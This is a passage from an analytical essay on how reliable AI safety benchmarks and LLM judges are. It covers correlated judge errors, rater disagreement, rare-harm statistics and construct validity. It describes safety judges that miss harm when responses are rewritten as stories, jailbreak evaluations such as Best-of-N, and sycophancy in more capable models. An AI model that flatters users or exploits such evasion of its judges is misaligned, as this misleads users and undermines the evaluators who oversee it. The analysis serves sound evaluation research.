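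On RewardBench, a more general dataset, the same three judges were 92% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.56. Mistakes in the reference labels could produce a correlation this high, so it doesn't necessarily show that better judges share more of their mistakes. Suppose three judges each err on 3% of pairs, independently, and 5% of the reference labels are wrong. The judges will appear to be 92% accurate with an error correlation of 0.59, because when a label is wrong, all three will usually answer correctly and be marked wrong.

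Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of faulty labels by flipping up to 10% of them at random, and the correlation hardly changed. However, they report this check for a panel of ten weaker judges, who made so many errors that a few bad labels had little influence. The check doesn't rule out a larger effect for judges who are right more than 90% of the time. On PKU-SafeRLHF, faulty labels could explain the whole correlation only if about a quarter of all labels were wrong, so genuine shared error is probably a larger part of that result.

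Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a better reference, the majority choice of 100 people on each item. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, but independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. Items that people found hard explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy. The task was unrelated to safety, so the figures may not carry over, but they show how much a unanimous vote can lead people to overestimate accuracy.

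Adding judges can make the labels worse. Caban cites a 2026 study by Gurram in which a panel of three LLMs had a kappa of 0.432 with human labels, while GPT-4o-mini alone had 0.567. The human annotators had a kappa of 0.835 with each other.

### Judges on unfamiliar responses

A judge that matches people on one set of responses may not match them on another. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 responses that people had already labelled, half harmful and half safe. An LLM rewrote each response in a different style without changing its meaning. People then labelled the rewritten responses, and their labels matched the original ones at least 99% of the time. Four specialised safety judges labelled both versions. The table shows their errors on the original responses and on versions rewritten as stories.

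| Judge | Harmful responses missed, original (of 50) | Harmful responses missed, story (of 50) | Safe responses flagged, original (of 50) | Safe responses flagged, story (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 | 35 | 5 | 2 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Three of the four judges missed more harm when responses were written as stories, so a panel of those three would have tended to make its new mistakes in the same direction. All four judges did slightly better when the responses were rewritten as bullet points. The sample is small, and changing one response moves a rate by two points.

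*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on the output of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to do what it was trained to refuse. The researchers sent 100 HarmBench requests to four models, both directly and with four kinds of attack. StrongREJECT, an automatic judge, screened the responses, and people labelled 6,642 of those it had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, the labellers considered only 1,437 (22%) of these harmful, although the paper attaches its percentages to the wrong groups.

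The researchers then tested four other judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, so guessing would be right half the time. On responses to direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for one model and 58% for another. For several requests, the four judges almost all agreed with each other but consistently disagreed with the human labels. Their errors also overlapped. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on responses that the other three all got wrong. If its errors had been independent of theirs, its accuracy would have stayed about the same.

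The screening removed most plain refusals, which are easy to label, and kept the harmless responses that had already misled one judge, so these results don't mean that judges mislabel half of all responses. The human labels also depend on a rubric that counts a response as harmful if it tries to comply, even if its instructions would not work. The researchers reviewed 90 of the labels they had bought from outside annotators and agreed with 95%. That figure also measures agreement, and raters with a stricter idea of harm might have agreed just as well on different labels.

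The errors matter most for attacks that make many attempts. Best-of-N, one of the attacks in the study, can generate up to 10,000 responses to a request, and evaluations often count an attack as successful if the judge flags any response. A judge that wrongly flags one safe response in 1,000 would produce ten false alarms on average in 10,000 safe responses, so the attack would almost always appear to succeed. In the case that *A Coin Flip for Safety* highlights, correcting for false alarms moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest.

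### When harm is rare

A judge with fixed error rates can still give very different results when harm becomes rarer. Suppose a judge flags 95% of harmful responses (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of safe ones (its specificity). On a test set that is half harmful, it is right 95% of the time and has a kappa of 0.90 with the correct labels.

Now suppose the judge reads 100,000 responses from real traffic, of which one in 1,000 is harmful:

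| | Harmful | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| Passed | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The judge flags 5.1% of the traffic, about 50 times the true rate of harm, and about 98% of its flags are false. It is still right 95% of the time, but its kappa with the correct labels is about 0.03.

A second judge with the same sensitivity and specificity helps only if its errors differ from the first judge's. If their errors are independent, the judges will disagree on thousands of responses, but both will flag about 90 harmful responses and 250 safe ones, so 27% of the responses that both flag will be harmful. If their errors are identical, the judges will agree perfectly, but 98% of the 5,090 responses they flag will still be safe.

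### Correcting for known errors

A researcher who knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity can estimate the true rate of harm from the rate of flags. The standard method is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and appears in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) as:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0509 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.90, or 0.001, which is the correct rate. The correction recovers the overall rate, but it can't identify which flagged responses are harmful.

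When harm is rare, its estimated rate depends heavily on the specificity the researcher assumes. Assuming 95.1% doubles the estimate to about 0.2%, while assuming 94.9% puts it below zero. Estimating specificity to within 0.1 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take about 180,000 safe responses with correct labels.

Real studies often have far fewer labelled cases. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which isn't about safety, one estimate of specificity depended on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had 48 labelled cases for each of the two groups it compared, and the corrected difference between them could have been anywhere from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points.

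The judge also has to be reasonably accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge monitoring AI agents that handled customers' transactions caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. It flagged nothing in one set of conversations, so no formula could recover the true defect rate by adjusting its flags.

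Finally, the judge's sensitivity and specificity must be the same on the responses being measured as on the labelled ones. Researchers often have to assume this without testing it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied one pair of error rates to comparisons between human reviewers, although its labelled set contained none. It called the assumption "plausible but untested".

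The story-style responses in *Know Thy Judge* show what can happen when the assumption fails. On the original responses, the HarmBench classifier had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 78%. Half of the stories were harmful, but the classifier flagged only 39% of all the stories. Correcting 39% with the original error rates gives 26%, which is further from the true 50% than the uncorrected figure. A company that uses error rates from a clean benchmark to correct its estimate of harm in real traffic could therefore make the estimate worse.

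An alternative is to collect correct labels for each model's own responses, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* discusses under the name PPI++. This avoids assuming that the judge makes the same errors on every model, but it requires a new set of labels for each one.

### Caban's argument about distorted inputs

The errors so far are in the labels, but raters can also agree because they have all seen the same misleading material. Caban gives the example of AI agents tested with simulated users. He cites a study by Seshadri and colleagues in which results from simulated and real users differed by an average of 11.7% for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3% for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

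He makes a related point about automatic rules, which always give the same verdict on the same answer. A rule that checks an answer for the word "Paris" would always accept the statement that Paris is not the capital of France, and no agreement statistic would reveal the mistake.

Caban is right that agreement can't show whether the input was realistic, which here means whether real users would have produced conversations like the simulated ones. But he goes too far when he says that such agreement is "diagnostic of nothing" except the raters' shared exposure to the distortion. It is some evidence that the judges labelled the conversations consistently, and their labels may even have been correct. The apology raters had the opposite problem, since the responses they labelled could be realistic and their labels still wrong. Outside experts could correct those labels, but checking the simulation's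 accuracy would require evidence from real users.

### When validities multiply

Caban's estimate that losses at three stages leave at most 42% of the valid signal comes from this formula:

V_total ≤ V1 × V2 × V3

V1 is how closely the test's tasks match the tasks it is meant to represent, V2 is how closely results with simulated users match results with real ones, and V3 is how consistently the judges' labels match an independent reference. He has not proved the formula, which depends on the failures at each stage being independent.

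Validities do multiply if each V is a correlation across models and each stage is a linear function of the one before, plus error unrelated to anything in the earlier stages. The correlation between the trait and the final score is then exactly the product of the separate correlations, so three correlations of 0.8 would give 0.51.

If the errors are related, the product can overstate or understate the overall correlation. Two stages with correlations of 0.8 have a product of 0.64, but the overall correlation could be anywhere from 0.28 to 1. It would be low if the errors reinforced each other, for instance if the prompts made apologetic models look too safe and the judge also favoured apologies. It would be high if the judge penalised apologies just enough to cancel the effect of the prompts. The product is therefore not an upper limit in general, although Caban says that it remains one even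 when one company's models write the tasks, play the users and judge the results.

His three quantities are also not correlations of this kind. He defines V1 by the overlap between two sets of tasks. If a benchmark contains only requests for fake bank messages and real users ask only for fake delivery notices, there is no overlap, so V1 and V_total are both zero. But the models that refuse one kind of request might be exactly the models that refuse the other, and then the benchmark would predict their behaviour very well.

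V3 is a statistic such as kappa, which can fall from 0.92 to 0.48 when harm becomes rarer, even if the raters are just as accurate. Using the lower figure in the formula would nearly halve V_total. Kappa also doesn't account for averaging over many responses. Even if V3 were a proper reliability, the formula would need its square root, which is the correlation with the true score. A reliability of 0.81 would therefore multiply the overall correlation by 0.9, not 0.81.

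The available estimates are also rough. Caban gives V1 as 0.62 for the retail tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, but he bases this on the benchmark's airline tasks, 38% of which were passed by agents that did nothing. He has no value of V3 for any of the five benchmark configurations he examines, mostly because they use automatic rules with no second rater, so he does not calculate V_total for any of them.

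## What disagreement between raters means

Low agreement between raters might make a benchmark invalid, even though high agreement isn't enough to make it valid. One benchmark developer whom Li and colleagues interviewed seemed to take this view when he called reliability a necessary condition for validity. This is true of scores, because a score that changes at random each time someone runs the test can't measure anything well. But when raters' errors are random, averaging many labels can produce a reliable score even if kappa is low. How much low agreement matters therefore depends on why the raters disagree.

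### Three causes of disagreement

Suppose four raters judge the earlier reply, in which the model refused to help with fraud but added a sample message "for staff training". One calls it unsafe, while Ann, Ben and Carla call it safe. Ann read only the refusal. Ben read the whole reply, but the guidelines don't say whether a refusal followed by usable help counts as a refusal, so he guessed. Carla read the whole reply, understood the guidelines and thinks the sample does more good than harm, because companies need realistic examples to train their staff.

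Ann was careless, Ben had an unclear rubric, and Carla has a different view of what counts as harm. An agreement statistic doesn't distinguish these causes, but further checks can. If researchers give raters the same responses again a month later, careless raters will often contradict themselves. Disagreement from an unclear rubric tends to be concentrated in one type of response and to shrink once someone adds a clarifying sentence. A real difference over harm usually remains after the clarification, and it makes a rater's labels predictable. For example, Carla would probably also accept a fake invoice for staff training.

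Careless errors are often random, so collecting more labels reduces their effect on how models rank. More labels help less when the rubric is unclear, because a different team might interpret it differently and nobody can say exactly what the score measures. If people disagree about what is harmful, a larger panel gives a better estimate of how many object to a response, but there may be no single correct label.

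### Two views among benchmark developers

The developers in Li and colleagues' interviews disagreed about which cause matters most. The one who worked on mental health said that even psychiatrists struggled to identify harm in their own field. He treated this as an obstacle, so his experts went through repeated discussions and rounds of labelling. The developer who worked on pluralism saw disagreement as information. She said the stereotypes people worry about in Western countries may differ from those elsewhere, and she wanted benchmarks to cover the full range of views.

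Either approach can go wrong if the developer misjudges the cause of a disagreement. Discussion helps Ann and Ben, but it may only teach Carla to give the label her colleagues expect. A developer who instead preserves every disagreement will also preserve Ann's mistake and may present it as a minority perspective.

### Differences between groups of raters

For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 123 people in the United States to rate 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each rater answered 16 safety questions about every conversation, and a single "yes" made the overall rating unsafe. Before studying the ratings, the researchers tried to remove careless raters, excluding 19 for poor work such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Just over 60% of the remaining 104 raters' judgments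 were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

A trust and safety expert also labelled each conversation, and a pool of five experts checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of conversations. The expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%.

Random mistakes are unlikely to explain such a lopsided result, because most would cancel out in a vote of 104 people. The experts, who also write guidelines for raters, may have applied a stricter standard or noticed harms that the public missed. The voting rule probably contributed too, since a conversation that 45 of the 104 raters considered unsafe would fall short of a majority. The 34% is therefore not an error rate for either group.

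Aroyo and colleagues also compared agreement within racial and ethnic groups. Latine raters agreed with each other significantly more than other groups did on a measure of inter-rater reliability. But when the researchers measured how many raters chose the most popular answer, White raters agreed the most and multiracial raters the least. The groups were small, with 22 Latine, 25 White and 13 multiracial raters.

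Agreement within groups doesn't show whether the groups differ from each other, since two groups could each agree internally and give the same labels. DICES allows direct comparisons between groups because every rater labelled every conversation. This is one reason *GRASP* (2023), a framework for studying how perspectives vary with group membership, used it. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere differences from rater error, poor task design and low-quality items.

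*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer estimate of how much rater characteristics matter. In the study, 100 people in the United States used their own values to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when the statistical model included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27.3%.

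The differences between groups were systematic but small. People with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ones. Race, income and the importance of religion did not significantly predict ratings by themselves, although some traits changed how strongly people reacted to particular harms.

GPT-5 predicted a person's ratings of 50 new prompts more accurately when given that person's ratings of 100 other prompts than when given everyone's average ratings. The average error was 19.5 points in the first case and 25.6 in the second. Random clicking would not be predictable in this way, so some of the disagreement must be stable. But it need not all come from different values. A person who rates everything 20 points higher than average is also predictable, even if they agree with everyone else about which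 prompts are worse.

Raters also probably disagreed more in *PluriHarms* than they would on an ordinary benchmark, because it deliberately used borderline prompts. It aimed to draw 64% of its prompts from the middle three of 11 harm levels. The raters judged requests, so their ratings don't show how much people would disagree about a model's replies.

### When experts disagree

Using experts doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists graded 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute joint practice session, they graded each response for eight qualities on five-point scales. The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist's grades ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, depending on the quality. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses involving hallucinations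 and suicidal thoughts and least about those involving ADHD, but the difference was only about 0.14 points.

The lowest correlation was for how well the chatbot made its limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a 2, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a 4. Interviews showed that they disagreed because the stricter psychiatrist gave high grades only if the chatbot explicitly reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if it didn't claim to provide therapy and suggested professional help.

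Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists had different clinical philosophies, which better measurement can't reconcile. But a rubric that stated whether a reminder was necessary would probably have removed most of this disagreement. The psychiatrists could have followed it without changing their minds about good care. Experts disagree on the question the rubric left unclear, so clarifying the rubric would mean choosing between their answers.

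Two other features of the study complicate its conclusion. When a rater gives nearly every response the same grade, the intraclass correlation can be low because the grades vary so little, much as kappa is low when harm is rare. The study also interprets the strict psychiatrist's high grades for potential harm as a sign of seeing more danger, but it describes all the scales as running from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). If that is correct, the strict psychiatrist considered the responses less harmful than the other raters did, which would weaken the evidence for a consistently cautious philosophy.

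Detailed criteria can produce much higher agreement. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) asked six clinicians to rate 90 simulated conversations for VERA-MH, a benchmark of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five dimensions, using a form with 30 specific items, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.77. Other clinicians might agree less, because these six all worked for the same company, trained on the rubric beforehand and received feedback after every 30 conversations.

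The three clinicians disagreed on 25% of ratings. The most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale. Bentley and colleagues think this suggests some definitions need to be clearer. The scoring rule may also have contributed, because one serious fault is enough for the worst rating. Two clinicians who differ only over whether the chatbot asked about suicide directly enough could therefore give opposite ratings.

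The pattern of dissent suggests that the rubric was not the only cause of disagreement. Each panel had one psychologist and two counsellors or therapists. In the 113 cases where two clinicians outvoted the third, the psychologist dissented only 7 times. If all three had been equally likely to dissent, the psychologist would have done so about 38 times. Differences in training, carefulness or clinical standards may explain this pattern, which is not visible in the consensus labels.

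### The clinicians in OpenAI's report

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports clinician agreement alongside estimates from real ChatGPT traffic. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses in difficult conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance on AI. They agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time.

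These percentages don't correct for chance, as kappa does. Agreement of 71% to 77% would mean a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54 if clinicians called half of the responses undesirable, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if they called a fifth undesirable. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), another mental-health benchmark, an LLM judge matched expert labels on 78% to 87% of counselling dialogues, but its kappas were only 0.33 to 0.39.

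The clinicians also found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. The effect of their disagreement on this result depends on why they disagreed. Suppose each clinician misjudges 15% of responses at random, which would produce agreement of about 75%. If the true share of undesirable responses fell from 40% to 20%, the clinicians would report a fall from 43% to 29%. They would therefore underestimate the improvement, reporting a reduction of 33% instead of 50%.

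Suppose the clinicians make no mistakes but half of them are stricter than the rest. The strict ones might see undesirable responses fall from 60% to 45%, and the lenient ones from 20% to 5%. Together they would report a 38% reduction, although it is 25% by the strict standard and 75% by the lenient one. The published figures support the claim that the new model did better on these difficult cases in the clinicians' combined judgment, but they don't show how much better it did by any one standard.

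OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which Bentley and colleagues put at roughly 1.2 million people. It also estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures describe how often users may be in distress, not how often ChatGPT responds badly. False alarms could inflate them, since a detector that wrongly flagged one message in 10,000 would by itself produce a rate of 0.01%. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

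The report's figure for deployment behaviour is OpenAI's estimate that, in recent traffic, responses that fell short of its guidelines were 65% to 80% less common than with the version of GPT-5 it released in August. The report doesn't give the starting rate, so a 65% reduction could be from 20% of relevant responses to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. Agreement between the clinicians can't validate this estimate, because they compared a different pair of models on unusually difficult cases, while the estimate measures compliance with OpenAI's guidelines in traffic.

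### How to raise agreement by measuring less

Developers can also raise agreement by discarding the items on which raters disagree. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and, according to Li and colleagues, found that developers had disclosed uncertainty about the labels in 94% of them. Developers often dealt with this uncertainty by setting a minimum level of agreement and excluding borderline cases that fell below it.

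In the invented benchmark of 200 prompts, raters disagreed about 18 of the model's responses. Suppose most of these were refusals followed by usable help, and the developer drops the 18 prompts that produced them. Agreement rises from 91% to 100%, and kappa rises from 0.56 to 1. The model's score rises from 88% to 92%, because 10 of its 24 failures were among the disputed responses.

The change can also reverse the ranking of two models. For example, a second model might refuse all 18 of those prompts outright but help with 20 of the other 182.

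| | All 200 prompts | After removing 18 contested prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 88% safe | 92% safe |
| Second model | 90% safe | 89% safe |

The second model is safer on the full benchmark, but the first looks safer on the shortened one. Both sets of scores may be accurate for the prompts they cover. But the shortened benchmark leaves out the kind of request on which the first model is weakest, so its scores can't support a claim about refusing harmful requests in general.

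Training raters to reach a consensus keeps all the items but can narrow the definition of harm. Suppose 60% of clinicians think that a chatbot need only suggest professional help, and 40% think that it must also say that it is an AI. If a reply suggests help but doesn't say that it comes from an AI, two randomly chosen clinicians will agree about it 52% of the time. If a training session teaches all the raters that suggesting help is enough, agreement rises to 100% and the reply counts as safe, even though 40% of clinicians outside the session would still object to it.

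This is why Jafari and colleagues worry that agreement after longer training would measure conformity rather than independent judgment. Training doesn't always produce conformity, since a colleague may point out a dangerous sentence that a rater missed. Researchers could check for it by recording each rater's label and reasons before and after the discussion. They could also give the written rubric to clinicians who weren't part of the discussion. If those clinicians choose the same labels, the rubric is clear enough to use, although they may still think it sets the wrong standard.

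### Alternatives to a single label

Developers can avoid some of these problems by publishing the share of raters who chose each label. Suppose 5% of raters object to each response from one model, and 45% object to each response from another. A majority vote would score both models as 100% safe, but the published shares would show the difference. They would not show why raters object, so developers would still have to check for careless work and unclear instructions.

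Separate scores for different groups can show whether a model is acceptable to most people but not to those it affects most, but they require many raters in each group. DICES has 13 multiracial raters, so an estimate of the share of multiracial people who object to one conversation could be off by about 27 percentage points. The *PluriHarms* results also suggest that demographic scores would miss most of the disagreement. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking expert raters to state their clinical approach before they begin, then reporting labels by approach.

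A developer can instead publish a policy and ask raters only whether a response complies with it. Carla could then mark the sample fraud message as a violation even if she thinks the policy is too strict. Disagreement would again indicate that a rater made a mistake or that the policy has a gap, and low agreement would be a good reason to distrust the labels. But the score would measure compliance with that policy, so readers who reject the policy would have little reason to accept the score as a measure of safety.

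A company must eventually decide whether to release a model, and for that it needs one threshold, however much its raters disagree. It can set that threshold without giving each response a single label, so it can still publish the distribution of ratings or separate scores for several groups of raters. For instance, it could decide not to release a model if more than 2% of the model's responses draw objections from at least 30% of raters. A majority vote also sets a threshold, at half the raters, and developers who use it rarely have to defend that choice.

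Keeping the distribution of ratings lets other people apply a different cutoff to the same labels. It also allows stricter cutoffs for worse harms, so that objections from 10% of raters might be enough to fail a response about suicide but not a rude joke. Setting cutoffs this way requires some measure of severity, which only 36 of the 210 benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' review had.

Jafari and colleagues suggest that strong disagreement should lead to more cautious behaviour or human review. They also suggest that developers of a tool for a known setting, such as a crisis hotline, could give more weight to experts whose approach suits that setting. Developers of a general-purpose chatbot can't do this, because they don't know whether the next user is curious about coping strategies or in immediate danger. Any single standard will probably be too strict for some users and too lenient for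 others.

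## Whether safety scores measure the trait they name

Even if every label in the invented benchmark is correct, so that the model gave no help with 176 of the 200 requests, its score of 88% could still be misleading. If half of the prompts are about fraud and half about violence, the model might have refused 98 of the fraud requests and 78 of the violent ones, while another model refused 78 and 98. Both would score 88%, but a bank would have good reason to prefer the first. The score describes a "tendency to refuse harmful requests" only if there is a single tendency that determines the responses to most of the prompts.

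### Content, convergent and discriminant evidence

Psychologists face the same problem when they design tests of intelligence or anxiety, and they look for several kinds of evidence. One kind, content evidence, comes from comparing the test items with the definition of the trait. If the definition covers all harmful requests but no prompt mentions weapons, the benchmark covers too little. If the prompts are so convoluted that weaker models misread them, the benchmark also tests reading comprehension.

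Convergent evidence that a test measures a trait is a strong correlation with other tests of that trait, and discriminant evidence is a weaker correlation with tests of different traits. A refusal benchmark should rank models in roughly the same order as other refusal benchmarks, and its ranking should be less similar to that of a maths benchmark. Researchers often compare benchmarks using a rank correlation, which is 1 if they put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if the orders are reversed.

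These correlations can be badly wrong if they come from only a few models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared benchmarks for AI agents. In R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and decides whether they are unsafe. In AgentHarm, the model acts as an agent and is given harmful tasks. Across seven models, scores for recognising safe records on R-Judge had a correlation of −0.64 with safety scores on AgentHarm, which looked like a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in size, positive or negative.

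### What the items cover

Most safety benchmarks cover a narrow range of risks and situations. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 (81%) test only for risks that their designers had already defined, using prompts chosen in advance to provoke them. Another 33 search for new ways to trigger familiar kinds of failure, for example by generating attacks automatically. Only two look for unforeseen risks. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and describe their counts as indicative, but the imbalance is too large for coding errors to explain.

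A benchmark can reasonably use a fixed list of known risks. Two hundred well-chosen fraud requests are a good test of whether a model refuses known kinds of fraud, but they are too narrow to test "safety". Only 34% of the benchmarks state which risks they leave out, so readers often have to work out for themselves what a score covers.

The review also found that 68% of the benchmarks test single exchanges, in which the model replies to one message. A fraudster might first ask for a polite payment reminder, then ask the model to make it sound like it came from a bank, and finally ask for a link and a deadline. A model could refuse every fraud request on a single-turn benchmark and still help this fraudster. The 79% of benchmarks that rely on pass/fail proportions measure how often a model helps but not how much help it gives, because a vague tip about impersonating a bank and a ready-to-send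 message each count as one failure.

A benchmark's name sometimes covers more than its items test. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 critical studies by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, gives the example of datasets that use English to represent culture as a whole.

### Whether benchmarks with the same label agree

Researchers can validate a new anxiety test by comparing its scores with those from an established one, but hardly any AI benchmark has been validated this way. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) therefore compared benchmarks with each other. They ran 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks, and labelled each benchmark by what its developers said it measured, such as "reasoning" or "refusal". They dropped four benchmarks on which the leading models' scores were too close together and four whose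 rankings seemed to depend on how models formatted their answers, which left 48.

Capability benchmarks with the same label consistently ranked models in similar orders, but safety benchmarks often didn't. For refusal, safety detection (recognising unsafe content) and bias, the correlations between benchmarks with the same label varied widely, and many were close to zero or negative. Two benchmarks labelled as measures of refusal may therefore rank the same two models in opposite orders.

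Random error can also weaken correlations, but it is probably a minor cause here, because most models answered hundreds of items on each benchmark. The labels are a more serious concern, because developers often describe the trait they want to measure vaguely, and the researchers had to decide which descriptions meant the same thing. Desai and colleagues don't treat the weak correlations as proof of bad construction, since one developer's idea of refusal may differ from another's and both may be reasonable. But if developers' ideas differ in this way, readers can learn little from a benchmark's name about what its score means.

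Scores on some pairs of safety benchmarks correlate strongly. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.89 across 134 models between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two sets of harmful requests. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a set of forbidden requests in jailbreak templates, after adjusting for the models' results on two knowledge tests. This correlation is good evidence that both measure compliance with harmful requests, but it comes from only 19 models, and its plausible range is 0.17 to 0.97.

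Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying dimensions that could account for the correlations among many scores. One dimension explained 47% of the variance in scores on eight safety benchmarks, and three explained 77%. The benchmarks didn't always group by what they are supposed to measure. Do-Not-Answer and HarmBench are both sets of requests that models should refuse, but Do-Not-Answer grouped with TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. That group was almost uncorrelated with the one containing HarmBench (0.01).

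### When the format matters more than the trait

Two tests can also agree because they share a method, such as multiple-choice questions or an LLM judge. Desai and colleagues looked for this effect in benchmarks of bias. If the benchmarks measure bias against particular groups, two tests of gender bias should rank models more similarly than the gender and race questions of a single test. They found the opposite. Something about each test's design, such as its wording or scoring method, seems to influence the ranking more than the group it asks about.

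They then asked whether benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal rank models more similarly when they claim to measure the same trait or when they share a scoring format. One version of the analysis divided formats into those with an LLM judge and all others. The coefficient was 0.526 for sharing a format and −0.058 for sharing a trait label, so a shared format helped predict how similarly two benchmarks ranked models, while a shared label did not.

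This result probably exaggerates the effect of format. In this version, a multiple-choice reasoning test and a comprehension test with fixed answers count as having the same format because neither uses an LLM judge. They also tend to rank models similarly, because capability benchmarks are hard to tell apart. Such pairs raise the coefficient for format and lower the one for label, whether or not LLM judges have any effect. When the researchers separated multiple-choice tests from other tests with fixed answers, both features mattered, but the coefficient for format (0.275) was still about twice the one for label (0.138).

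The eight benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed may show a similar effect. AdvBench and Health-ORSC formed their own group, which the researchers named "contextual harm". They are also the only two that score responses by searching for particular strings of text, so the group might reflect either how models handle harm in context or which models use the expected phrases. The researchers describe their group names as summaries, not necessarily validated traits.

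### Safety scores and general capability

A safety benchmark provides no discriminant evidence if its scores mostly track how capable models are. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested for this with 26 chat models. They combined 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into one capability score, then correlated it with scores on safety benchmarks. About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests knowledge of everyday moral norms, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA. A company could therefore raise these scores by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to.

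Scores on other benchmarks correlated negatively with capability, at between −0.28 and −0.43 for resistance to three kinds of jailbreak and −0.67 for resistance to sycophancy. More capable models were thus more likely to repeat a user's opinion back. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge track capability while tests of behaviour may not. A later benchmark of dangerous inclinations in AI agents, *PropensityBench* (2025), fits this pattern because its scores were only weakly related to models' ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

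If a benchmark's scores correlate highly with capability, its ranking adds little to what a general exam would have shown, and a rising score is weak evidence of work on safety in particular. The benchmark may still measure the right trait. If capable models really do repeat fewer misconceptions, they should score higher on an accurate test of truthfulness. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, since random scores would also be unrelated to capability.

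BBQ matters most here because its accuracy score is often the only measure of bias that companies report for new commercial models. Each item describes a situation and asks a question that invites a stereotyped answer. In one example from Desai and colleagues, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it misread the description.

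Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). The comparison is somewhat unfair to BBQ, because bias benchmarks agree so poorly with each other that a good measure of bias might also fail to match them. But Ren and colleagues had already found a more specific problem. Scores on BBQ items whose text supplies the answer had a correlation of 0.77 with capability, while scores on the ambiguous items, whose text does not, had a correlation of −0.37. An overall accuracy figure that mixes the two could rise because a model has improved at reading comprehension, even if it stereotypes people as often as before when the text is unclear.

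Incapable models can also look safe. AgentHarm's main score depends on how much of a harmful task the agent completes, whether or not it refuses, so an agent that tries to help and fails may score well. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score. It is a small model with one of the lowest results on a science exam, and it was the worst of the 18 models at recognising safe records on R-Judge, getting only 4% right. Incompetence can't fully explain the scores, since Mistral Nemo had a similar exam result and one of the poorer AgentHarm scores. Separating refusals from failed attempts would show how much of each score reflects a safe inclination.

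### Over-refusal as the clearest success

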